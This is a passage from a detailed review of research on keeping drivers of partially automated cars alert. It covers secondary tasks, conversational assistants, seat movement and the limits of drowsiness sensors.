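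Even the AAA Foundation's study of more than 230 drivers will probably record too few crashes to compare drowsy drivers' crash rates with and without automation. If each drives 12,000 miles a year for the full 18 months, they will cover about four million miles. At roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, close to the US average, that would produce about eight crashes from all causes. Tesla may be better placed to make the comparison. A message that tells a drowsy driver to switch on FSD implies that the car can detect drowsiness during manual driving, so the company could count drowsiness detections per mile with the system on and off and match them to its crash records.

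## Do mild secondary tasks restore alertness or only distract?

Answering a few short spoken questions can help people supervising automation notice more hazards, but the best evidence comes from one laboratory experiment. Films, books and games also keep drivers awake, but they take their eyes off the road, which is safe only if the car warns them whenever they need to take over. Researchers first tested extra tasks on drivers who were doing the steering.

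### Conversation for tired drivers

Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, describe a 1985 experiment by Drory in which people drove for seven hours. Those who occasionally reported the odometer reading aloud drove better than those with no extra task. Mishler and Chen add that participants drove a simulated truck and gave the reports every 15 minutes. A 2009 experiment by Gershon and colleagues, also described in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), used a monotonous 140-minute drive. Drivers' speed and lane position became more variable over time, but the increase was smaller when they played a trivia game.

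Atchley and Chan (2011) used an even simpler task, in which drivers heard a word and said the first word that came to mind. On a drive of about 25 minutes, the task improved lane keeping when drivers started it near the end, but not when they did it throughout.

Atchley, Chan and Gregersen then tried the same task on a 90-minute simulated drive in a darkened room, with four groups of ten students. One group did the word task only in about the last ten minutes. Another did it for the first ten minutes and then for two minutes in every ten. A third listened to a radio programme, and the fourth just drove. In the last ten minutes, the cars of the students who had just started the word task wandered least within the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.46 for the radio listeners, 0.49 for those who did the word task on and off, and 0.55 for those who just drove. Brain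 recordings also suggested that the late starters had become more alert.

The researchers concluded that the task works best when drivers do it at the time of greatest fatigue. But according to their description of the method, the late starters talked throughout the last ten minutes, while the other word group talked for only two of those minutes. The late starters may have done better only because they were talking more at the time.

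Lane keeping is the wrong measure for a supervising driver, because a Level 2 car does that itself. What the driver notices matters more, and those results were less encouraging. In a surprise test after the drive, students who had done the word task on and off recalled 34 percent of the billboards they had passed, even though they had talked for less than a third of the drive. Those who just drove recalled 64 percent. Students who started the task late also recalled 64 percent, but they had passed most of the billboards before they started.

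Other researchers had found that secondary tasks clearly impaired performance. In Helton and Russell's letter-watching experiments, the vigilance decrement grew when people also had to remember words or positions. Drivers who used phones detected fewer hazards and had more collisions in a 2018 meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues, which Mishler and Chen cite. Across these conflicting results, Mishler and Chen saw that the tasks that helped were mostly brief and occasional, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous, to load working memory and to overlap with the watching.

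### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen designed a brief, occasional task and tested it on 117 students with driving licences, aged about 20 on average. The students watched a 45-minute video of a drive on a 27-inch monitor, believing they were helping to train an automated car. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, 1,350 in all. Of these, 68 crossed the centre line, and the students had five seconds to press the space bar each time one did.

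A third of the students did nothing else. The rest also heard eight recorded questions at unpredictable moments and answered yes or no aloud. One group heard simple general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other group heard questions that required looking at the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles an hour. The two sets of questions were about equally long.

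| | No questions | General-knowledge questions | Questions about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 94.5% | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Hazards missed, out of 68 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Sensitivity (A′, where 1 is perfect) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Criterion (B″D, where higher means more reluctant to respond) | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.069 |
| Workload rating | 8.40 | 7.41 | 8.35 |

General-knowledge questions therefore saved the average student two or three misses in 45 minutes. The differences in detection, sensitivity and criterion were statistically significant, but the difference in workload was not. (A′ and B″D serve the same purposes as d′ and c but don't assume bell curves.)

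The benefit appeared as the drive went on. All three groups detected fewer hazards in the second quarter of the drive than in the first. Detection then held steady in the general-knowledge group but fell again in the other two groups before levelling off.

Reaction times slowed in all three groups, from an average of 1,028 milliseconds in the first quarter to 1,114 in the last, and the questions made no reliable difference. A car at 100 km/h travels about two and a half metres in the extra 86 milliseconds. The questions may have interrupted long lapses of attention, which can make a person miss a hazard altogether, without preventing a more gradual slowing. The 30-second breaks in the early clock experiment were more effective because they also reduced the slowing.

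### Why questions about the road did not help

Mishler and Chen think the two kinds of question had different effects because only the questions about the road took students' eyes off the oncoming cars. In their view, both kinds made the students more engaged, but the extra visual work of the road questions cancelled out this benefit.

The layout of the video supports this explanation, because the signs and other objects in the questions were all on the right-hand side of the road, while the dangerous cars came from the opposite lane. But no question coincided with a hazard, so students can't have missed a hazard because they were busy answering. If competition explains the misses, its effect must have lasted beyond the questions themselves. Students might have kept glancing to the right in case another question came, or the searching might have tired them.

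Alternatively, general-knowledge questions may have helped by giving students a short break from watching. Mishler and Chen recommend such questions as "infrequent and intermittent breaks." A question about the speed limit does not provide a break, because students have to watch more closely to answer it.

Neither set of questions made the decrement worse, which counts against the simplest overload theories, and the questions about the road did not help, which counts against the simplest underload theories. Mishler and Chen conclude that attentional resources run down and that people also disengage. They take the fall in sensitivity over the drive as a sign of depletion, and the students' growing reluctance to respond as a sign of disengagement.

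The evidence for two separate causes is weak, because lapses alone can lower measured sensitivity and also make people appear more cautious. Mishler and Chen advise interpreting the signal detection figures carefully because the students gave few false alarms. The questions reliably reduced the shift towards caution (p = .045), but their effect on the decline in sensitivity could have been due to chance (p = .114). This favours the view that the questions kept people engaged over the view that they preserved a supply of attention. The questionnaires support neither view, since engagement fell and distress rose in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them.

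### From a space bar to a car

The experiment is closer to Mackworth's clock test than to driving. The students had no steering wheel or mirrors and looked for only one kind of hazard, which appeared about every 40 seconds. Mishler and Chen chose this set-up to control as many variables as possible, and they recommend repeating the experiment in a simulator. The comparison between groups is sound, but the gain of 3.5 percentage points may not carry over to a motorway, where a driver waits hours for a hazard. The gain could be larger there because the driver has more time to drift off, or smaller because a commuter who has heard a hundred easy questions may answer them without becoming much more alert.

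North Carolina State University's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) describes two experiments that came closer to ordinary driving by letting people do other things while they supervised the car. Drivers received prompts about driving, prompts from everyday conversation or no prompts. In one experiment, drivers could choose whether to do a side task. Those who answered prompts about driving monitored the road better and took over more successfully. According to AlphaGalileo's press release of the same title, everyday prompts also improved performance, though by less. In the other experiment, the researchers paid drivers to solve difficult anagrams, and the prompts made almost no difference.

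Questions about driving worked best at NC State and not at all for Mishler and Chen. The most likely reason is where people were looking before the question. Mishler and Chen's students had nothing to look at but the road. Some of the NC State drivers were busy with something else, and a question about driving may have drawn their eyes back to the road. If that is right, a car could choose its questions based on where the driver has been looking, though nobody has tested this yet. It could ask a general question of someone who has been staring ahead for 20 minutes and a question about driving of someone who has been looking down.

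Many in-car messages are not designed to keep the driver alert. In *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles*, Proskurin and Greenlee (2025) proposed an experiment in which people in a partially automated car would look for hazards with and without push notifications from its console. They predicted that notifications would reduce vigilance and slow reactions. A three-page conference paper on push notifications, *Examining Driver Vigilance in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2025), followed a few months later.

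Harm from notifications would be consistent with Mishler and Chen's result. A notification on a screen competes for the driver's visual attention, as the questions about the road did, and may concern something she would rather think about than the traffic. A benefit would be more surprising and would suggest that almost any interruption is better than uninterrupted monitoring.

### Films, books and quizzes

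Longer and more absorbing tasks are effective at keeping drivers awake. For *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving* (2015), Miller, Sun and colleagues had 48 Stanford students ride in a simulated automated car for three 8.5-minute stretches. Each student supervised the car, watched an animated film and read part of a novel on a tablet, in varying order. The researchers counted students as drowsy if they yawned at least twice or closed their eyes for more than five seconds.

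In the third stretch, 13 of the 16 students supervising showed these signs, compared with three of the 32 watching or reading. (The article's summary gives 27 percent and 6 percent, apparently using all 48 students as the denominator for both.) Only three supervisors had looked drowsy in the first stretch. The supervisors in the third stretch had already spent two stretches watching or reading, so any protection from a film or book evidently did not last long after it ended.

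After each stretch, the car announced that the driver had five seconds to take control, and soon afterwards another car cut in or a pedestrian stepped out. In the third stretch, supervisors pressed the button to take over after 3.7 seconds on average, a second sooner than those who had been watching or reading. The groups did not differ reliably in how quickly they avoided the hazard. Because the announcement gave everyone time to put down the tablet, the experiment belongs with the Level 3 evidence and doesn't show how a reader would respond to an unannounced hazard.

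A dull task doesn't keep drivers awake. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues gave 56 BMW employees two 25-minute rides in a simulated Level 3 car. On one ride they answered multiple-choice quiz questions on a tablet, a task modelled on one that Schömig and colleagues found activating in a 2015 study of highly automated driving. On the other they watched letters change every 10 to 15 seconds and touched the screen whenever a "p" appeared. Sleepiness ratings and eyelid closure rose during the letter task but not during the quiz.

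The letter task was a vigilance task, and nobody rode without a task, so the experiment shows that a quiz is better than a monotonous task but doesn't compare it with only watching the road. Takeover times after a request didn't differ reliably between the two tasks. In a similar simulator experiment described in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, drivers braked sooner for a crashed car after a quiz than after a monotonous task, but felt just as sleepy.

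Mild secondary tasks may distract older drivers without restoring their alertness. In *Age-related differences in effects of non-driving related tasks on takeover performance*, Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2020) compared young, middle-aged and older people in a Level 3 simulator. During each drive of about 30 minutes, participants did no secondary task, watched a video, or alternated between watching a video and playing a game. At the end, they had to take over and change lanes to avoid a collision.

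Both kinds of entertainment kept the younger drivers from getting drowsy, and these drivers took over at least as well as they did without it. For older drivers, the entertainment did not affect drowsiness but made takeovers worse, especially when they had switched between the video and the game. The results for middle-aged drivers were in between. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against recommending such tasks to drivers in general. Most other experiments in this field tested students or young employees, so their results may be too favourable.

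### After the conversation ends

A task that helps only while the driver is doing it would have to continue for the whole journey. In *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014) had people answer trivia questions or talk on the phone during tiring simulated drives. Both tasks reduced the loss of engagement and improved driving at the time, but drivers responded no faster to a sudden event later.

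*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* reports the same pattern in 180 students, but it isn't independent confirmation because it reuses data from an earlier conference paper, probably the one just discussed. The emergency came in the last five minutes, after everyone had gone back to driving by hand. Drivers who had talked or played trivia felt less tired but braked no sooner. But in an earlier experiment by the same team, texting or talking during the automated part of the drive prevented slow braking afterwards, so the question is still open.

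Mishler and Chen's result also suggests that the benefit outlasts the question. No hazard coincided with a question, so the students who caught more hazards must have caught them between questions, in gaps that averaged more than five minutes. A few minutes of benefit would be enough for a driver who got a question from the car every five minutes, but perhaps not for one who played a single quiz at the start of a three-hour journey.

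### Awake but looking away

The most serious objection to secondary tasks at Level 2 is that a driver who is wide awake but looking at a tablet can miss a silent failure as easily as one who has dozed off. The Technical University of Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) reports that psychologists at the university and the vehicle inspection company DEKRA tested this with 36 people on a closed circuit. After several uneventful laps, the car without warning drove over a stop line, drifted into the opposite lane or swerved around an obstacle that wasn't there. One group had to watch the car and step in when necessary, while the other also did a visually demanding task on a mounted tablet.

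Depending on the failure, 58 to 89 percent of drivers with the tablet did not take over correctly in time, compared with 24 to 61 percent of those who only watched. When the car gave a takeover warning without any real danger, both groups took over successfully. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, similarly concluded that in highly automated driving, other tasks affect the safety of a takeover most when the driver has to notice the need for it unaided.

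Supporters of secondary tasks can reply that drivers without one often become drowsy. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl's group suggests that drivers of highly automated cars may need either fatigue monitoring or "controllable distraction" to stay alert. The Dresden experiment could not test this because it had no long, monotonous drive to make people sleepy. Hübner (2022) reports in *People fail to suddenly take control* that even among the drivers who only watched, more than 60 percent failed to stop the car at the stop line, at no more than 50 km/h.

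How far this reply succeeds depends on how long the task occupies the driver and how much she misses meanwhile. Let *N* be the share of hazards a driver misses with no task, *B* the share she misses between tasks, and *D* the share she misses while doing one. A task that takes up a share *s* of the drive reduces her total misses only if:

*s* < (*N* − *B*) ÷ (*D* − *B*)

In Mishler and Chen's experiment, *N* was 5.5 percent and *B*, for general-knowledge questions, was 2.0 percent. They did not measure *D*, so the table includes several possible values. It is based on the assumptions that hazards are equally likely at any moment and that a longer task would bring no extra benefit.

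| Hazards missed during the task | Most time the task can take in a 45-minute drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 minutes |
| 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 20% | 8.6 minutes |
| 10% | 19 minutes |

Eight questions of five seconds each take 40 seconds, so they would do more good than harm even if drivers missed every hazard while answering. A film that lasts the whole drive would do more good than harm only if the driver missed fewer hazards while watching it than she would without it. Judging by the failure rates in Dresden, that would be true only of a driver already close to sleep.

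The reply therefore holds for short spoken questions but not for films, books or tablet games at Level 2. A driver too sleepy to supervise without a film needs to stop driving.

### What separates help from harm

Researchers have rarely changed one feature of a task at a time, so it is hard to say which features matter most. The brief tasks in these experiments were mostly spoken and easy, while the long ones were mostly visual and absorbing. Mishler and Chen's comparison of two sets of questions comes closest to isolating one feature, because the sets were similar in length and number and differed mainly in whether the driver had to look for the answer. Their comparison gives good reason to prefer tasks that leave the eyes free.

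The main evidence for keeping tasks brief is the arithmetic above and Atchley and Chan's short drive, in which the word task helped only when drivers saved it for the end. To restore alertness, a task also seems to need a response from the driver. In the 90-minute drive, radio listeners kept their lane better than those who just drove, but their brain recordings showed less alertness than those of drivers who started the task late. Flynn-Evans and colleagues found that drivers who listened to music while supervising the automation still showed more signs of sleepiness than when they steered.

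Answering a question can require memory without loading it heavily. Gershon's drivers had to recall facts they already knew, and Atchley's had to say whatever word came to mind. Helton and Russell's memory tasks would compete more directly with remembering what the car has just done. Asking a driver for the capital of Peru is probably safer than asking her to add up her quiz score.

The effect also depends on whether the driver can set the task aside. Atchley and colleagues note that people can give a conversation lower priority when something else needs their attention, but find this harder with a word game that requires constant answers. They cite an experiment in which people tracking several moving objects responded more slowly during a word game than during a conversation. The paid anagrams at NC State may have been harmful for a similar reason, because every glance at the road took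 time the driver could have spent earning money. A driver who sets her own pace can stop when traffic gets heavier, though she may not want to if she is absorbed in a book.

If the car controls when it asks questions, it can withhold them in heavy traffic or near roadworks. But it can't copy the most protective feature of Mishler and Chen's experiment, in which the researchers knew when every hazard would appear and scheduled no questions near it. A car can't predict its own silent failures, so it will eventually ask a question at a dangerous moment. Drivers must be able to ignore questions without penalty, and designers need to measure how many hazards drivers miss while answering.

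## What can the car do to keep its supervisor alert?

A car can talk to its driver, play games with her or move her seat, all of which can make her feel more alert for a while, but few experiments show that she then notices more hazards. A car can also monitor her for signs of drowsiness, but sensors detect closed eyes much better than they detect a wandering mind.

Preventing fatigue and relieving it are different problems, and *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* lists both as unsolved. *Beyond Detection* (2025), a systematic review of 34 studies, covers strategies for both. In *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving*, Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 Level 3 studies and found that most remedies reduced fatigue but few improved takeovers. One reason may be that takeover requests also rouse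 tired drivers, so there is little left for a remedy to improve. A remedy might help more when the car gives no warning, but these studies can't show that.

### A car that starts a conversation

In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a voice assistant called Zoe in a real Level 3 car on a closed track. Zoe used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to generate its replies during the conversation. Forty people each rode for about 55 minutes. They spent the first half hour watching short documentaries and taking over the driving when asked, then sat through seven three-minute laps with nothing to do. At the start of the sixth lap, Zoe talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

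People who talked to Zoe rated themselves less sleepy afterwards than before, and less sleepy than the silent group (p = .028). But they gave the later rating about a minute after the conversation ended, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasted. Participants also weren't very sleepy to begin with, as the two groups together averaged 4.3 out of 9 on the Karolinska scale before the conversation. The car issued a takeover request on the last lap, but the article doesn't report how people responded.

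Some participants enjoyed the conversation, while one called it alerting but "really boring". Another touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, apparently mistaking the voice for a takeover request. Some said talking made it harder to concentrate on the road, a complaint more common among those who had not become sleepier during the drive. An assistant that interrupts all drivers on a schedule may therefore bother those who need it least.

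Conversation has had larger effects in simulators. In an experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, which Loew's group reviewed, 24 people made 30-minute Level 3 drives with and without an assistant that spoke every three minutes. Six people nodded off without the assistant and none with it. Average takeover times did not differ reliably, but people got their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals sooner after talking. According to Cockram and colleagues, a follow-up found that drivers with the assistant were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully.

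NC State's two experiments with prompts are closer to Level 2 supervision. In each experiment, 24 people each made six simulated drives. The car beeped and displayed a question about driving, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. The questions helped unless drivers were solving anagrams for money.

Better monitoring and takeovers are stronger evidence of safer supervision than a lower sleepiness rating, but the researchers did not measure fatigue or how long the benefit lasted. Every drive included a takeover, so participants had good reason to expect one. Drivers also had to look at a display to read the questions. Spoken questions, like Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge questions, would avoid this.

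### Games, spoken road signs and a moving seat

A game can make drivers less sleepy without making them quicker in an emergency. In a simulator experiment by Cockram and colleagues, a driving game with quiz questions delayed fatigue, as did a human co-driver. The 31 participants drove by hand for more than two hours on each of three days: once alone, once with the co-driver and once with the game, which ran for about five minutes in every 15. Their sleepiness rose by 2.2 points on the Karolinska scale when they drove alone and by 1.4 with the game. With the game, they also recognised more of the out-of-place road signs they had passed. But when a wild boar ran out near the end, they took 2.0 seconds to respond with the game and 1.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

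The game rewarded people for paying attention to their surroundings, which may be why they remembered the signs, but it did not train them to brake for animals. Designers who want drivers to notice stopped traffic may need a game about traffic, not just a stimulating one.

Reading road signs aloud has a similar limitation. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 39 people in a simulator. The car controlled only the speed and the driver steered, which is Level 1, although the paper calls it partially automated driving. On one of two drives (about 90 minutes in total), a voice read out each electronic road sign before the driver could see the text clearly. Drivers had to take control when a sign required a lane change. They also had to brake when the car in front slowed down, but ignore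 brake lights that flashed for only half a second.

With the voice, drivers responded to the signs from an average of 158 metres away, compared with 67 metres without it. At 110 km/h, that gave them three more seconds. Their sensitivity (d') also rose from 3.54 to 3.80. But the voice told them what was on the sign before they could read it, so they may have done better without being more alert.

The brake lights were a better test of alertness because the voice gave no information about them. Drivers responded to them no faster or more accurately with the voice than without it. The group that had the voice on its first drive responded faster on both drives, at 1.8 seconds against 2.15 for the other group, and the researchers suggest that the early messages had a lasting effect on alertness. But the two groups already differed in how prone they were to mind-wandering, which could also explain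 the gap. The brain recordings don't show which explanation is right. In the group that began without the voice, alpha waves were stronger on the second drive, even though the voice was now on.

*Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver's Passive Task-Related Fatigue* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a remedy that doesn't take up the driver's attention. Twenty people drove a Hyundai on a quiet Korean motorway for 90 minutes on each of two days. The seat stayed still on one day, and on the other its back and cushion tilted by about five degrees during the second half of the drive to stretch and bend the driver's body.

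The share of time that drivers' eyes were mostly closed rose from 0.49 percent in the first half to 0.76 percent in the second when the seat was still, but did not rise reliably when the seat moved. Drivers' ratings of their own drowsiness rose about half as much with the moving seat as with the still one. The benefit seems to have lasted for 45 minutes while the seat was moving, but nobody tested what happened after it stopped.

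The motorway study's researchers switched off the car's driving aids, so participants drove manually, and they did not test responses to hazards. An earlier laboratory study by the same team is more encouraging about such responses. Drivers' braking responses slowed by 93 milliseconds in the second half of a 90-minute drive with a normal seat, but not with a moving one. A Hyundai employee co-wrote the motorway study, so an independent test with drivers supervising automation would be useful.

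### Giving back the wheel

If automation tires drivers by giving them too little to do, the simplest remedy is to make them drive. Loew's group reviewed a Level 3 simulator study by Bourrelly and colleagues in which 30 people watched a film while the car drove for ten minutes, then an hour, then another ten minutes, and took over after each period. After the hour they were more tired, took longer to regain control and manoeuvred more sharply than after the short periods. They were no more tired in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

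Taking over therefore seems to have undone the effects of the long period, though some drivers had just had to steer around a simulated crash, which would wake most people. Bourrelly and colleagues recommend more frequent takeovers, but their experiment can't show how frequent they should be, because they tested no length between ten minutes and an hour.

Returning steering to the driver is a better remedy for passive fatigue than for lost sleep. If steering only hides sleepiness, as Flynn-Evans and colleagues argue, a driver who slept four hours will look more alert with her hands on the wheel but will need sleep just as much. She will also lose the lane keeping that might have saved her. The car would therefore need to detect whether she is passively fatigued or short of sleep before handing back control.

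### What the sensors can detect

Carmakers can combine several sensors, but each misses something important.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel torque | The small turning force of the driver's hands | Hands off the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and whether she is awake |
| Gaze camera | The direction of the head and eyes | Long glances at a phone or screen | Daydreaming by a driver who faces the road |
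| Eyelid camera | How far the lids close, and for how long | Advancing drowsiness and sleep | Inattention with open eyes |
| Heart monitor | Heart rate and the variation between beats | Bodily changes that often accompany sleepiness | What the driver is looking at, and often why her heart rate has changed |

A gaze camera can't confirm attention, because a driver who is facing the lorry ahead but planning dinner can look identical on video to one who is watching it. The distracted driver may still see the brake lights but take longer to realise that her own car isn't slowing. Torque sensors are even easier to satisfy, and some of Cooper's commuters silenced warnings by touching the wheel.

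Eyelid measures can also be slow. Lee's team calculated PERCLOS over three minutes at a time. A four-second eye closure, long enough for a driver to miss a failure, raises the three-minute figure by only 2.2 percentage points. A car that relied on this average might wait for several such closures before warning her, so it should also time each closure.

### How good is a heart monitor?

A heart monitor works in the dark and doesn't need a view of the driver's face. Lu, Karlsson and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices in Manual and Partial Automated*, fitted chest bands to 43 people on real roads. Each drove four times, with and without Level 2 automation, after normal sleep and after too little. They rated their sleepiness every five minutes, and the researchers trained a computer program to tell sleepy periods from alert ones. Automation made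 little difference to the link between heartbeat and sleepiness, which suggests a monitor developed for ordinary cars could also work at Level 2.

The program's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.76. This is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen sleepy period as sleepier than a randomly chosen alert one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the length of the drive and whether it was day or night raised the AUC to 0.88.

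Those additions are sensible, but they don't measure the individual driver's state. They could mislead the system about a night nurse who is wide awake at two in the morning or a new parent who is exhausted at noon. The higher score may also overstate the improvement if most of the sleep-deprived drives took place at night, as they did in Ahlström's Swedish experiment.

An AUC of 0.88 sounds high, but it could still mean many false alarms. If the scores for sleepy and alert periods form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between them is:

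d' = √2 × z(AUC)

This gives a d' of 1.00 for an AUC of 0.76 and 1.66 for 0.88. Suppose someone drives for 100 hours, or 1,200 five-minute periods, and is sleepy in 60 of those periods. The table shows what she could expect from a car that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and from one that allows false alarms in only 2 percent of the periods when she is alert.

| AUC and setting | Sleepy periods detected, out of 60 | False alarms in 100 hours |
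|---|---|---|
| 0.76, balanced | 41 | 352 |
| 0.88, balanced | 48 | 231 |
| 0.76, few false alarms | 9 | 23 |
| 0.88, few false alarms | 21 | 23 |

With the balanced setting, even the better program would give more than two false alarms an hour, and most drivers would soon ignore it. With the stricter setting, it would miss about two-thirds of the sleepy periods. Heart data would be more useful combined with other measures. For example, it could be used to make an eyelid camera more sensitive when both point to sleepiness.

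### Bored drivers and sleepy drivers

Lu's group found that severe sleepiness went with a slower and more variable heartbeat. A detector built on that pattern could fail on a driver who is merely bored. Wang, Ayas and colleagues, in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, compared four sets of recordings in which people had become drowsy or tired for different reasons. Among 27 drivers on monotonous Level 2 drives of up to an hour and a half, drowsiness went with a *faster* heart rate. Among sleep-deprived Level 3 drivers, it seems to have gone with a slower one, as in Lu's data. (The article prints a positive figure for this result but a wholly negative confidence interval, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

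Some of the difference may come from how drowsiness was rated, since independent raters judged the bored drivers from video while the sleep-deprived drivers rated themselves. Even so, a carmaker that trains its detector only on people kept awake all night would be taking a risk, because many Level 2 drivers will be rested and underloaded.

Drivers also differ from one another. For *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals in Real-World Automated*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) recorded four men in a Level 2 Toyota Prius on public motorways. A wristband measured their heart rate, sweating, skin temperature and arm movements while they acted out 16 situations, such as looking away or taking their hands off the wheel. The researchers trained a program to sort each moment into one of four levels of awareness. When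 trained on one driver, the program was right 92.68 percent of the time for that driver, but its accuracy fell to 54 percent when it was trained on several drivers.

The figure for individual drivers is probably too high. The program analysed 30-second stretches of data that began only three seconds apart, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 seconds. The researchers divided the stretches at random between training and testing, so many test examples consisted mostly of data used in training. The arm movements may also have revealed which situation the driver was acting out. It would be fairer to train the program on one journey and test it on another.

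The four men were also pretending to be inattentive, not becoming drowsy. If detecting drowsiness does require a personal model, a new owner's car would have to learn what she looks like when she is sleepy, and it would be least reliable in those first weeks.

### What regulators and insurers ask for

Wang and colleagues note that a 2021 European Union regulation defines driver drowsiness by drivers' own ratings on the Karolinska scale, while some Chinese standards rely on visible signs such as blinking and yawning. Drivers don't always know how sleepy they are. Scanlon's drivers in Oldenburg did not report the extra drowsiness measured from their eyelids. If a carmaker adjusts its detector to match drivers' ratings, it may miss the same signs that drivers miss. The hand and gaze monitoring that UN Regulation No 171 requires at Level 2 would not make up for this, since a tired driver can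 comply with it for hours.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organization funded by insurers, recommend that Level 2 cars monitor drivers for signs of disengagement and make clear where and how people can safely use the system (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021, *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*). Carmakers don't have to follow these recommendations. A driver may not understand what she is supposed to watch for, and the recommendations address this problem, which better sensors can't solve.

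### After the alarm

Once a car detects drowsiness, it can try to wake the driver or make the drive less dangerous. Weinbeer and colleagues asked 31 people to rate both kinds of response, in another study that Loew's group reviewed. People favoured an upright seat, brighter interior lighting and suitable tasks for waking the driver. They also favoured having the car lower its top speed, stop changing lanes and move to the slow lane. These ratings were opinions, and nobody measured whether the responses worked.

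Slowing down helps even if the driver stays drowsy. A car reaches a stopped lorry 100 metres away in 2.8 seconds at 130 km/h and in 3.6 seconds at 100 km/h, and at the lower speed it also needs less distance to stop. But on a fast motorway a slow car can be a hazard to the traffic behind it, so the car would have to change lanes before slowing down.

Loew and colleagues cite evidence that the methods of waking a driver tested in earlier research on manual driving work for only 10 to 20 minutes. They recommend starting a countermeasure once the driver is tired and continuing it for as long as possible, because she returns to the same monotony when it stops. That advice suits Level 3, where she may look away from the road, but at Level 2 a long, absorbing task would create the distraction the car is supposed to prevent.

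An alarm does not make up for lost sleep. If a driver starts a two-hour journey home at midnight and each alert keeps her awake for 20 minutes, she will need at least six alerts, and she will be sleepier at each one. A car that has to wake its driver twice should direct her to the nearest safe place to stop and sleep. Weinbeer's participants found a rest-area break one of the more acceptable responses, although it is easier to accept the idea in a study than to stop when half an hour from home.
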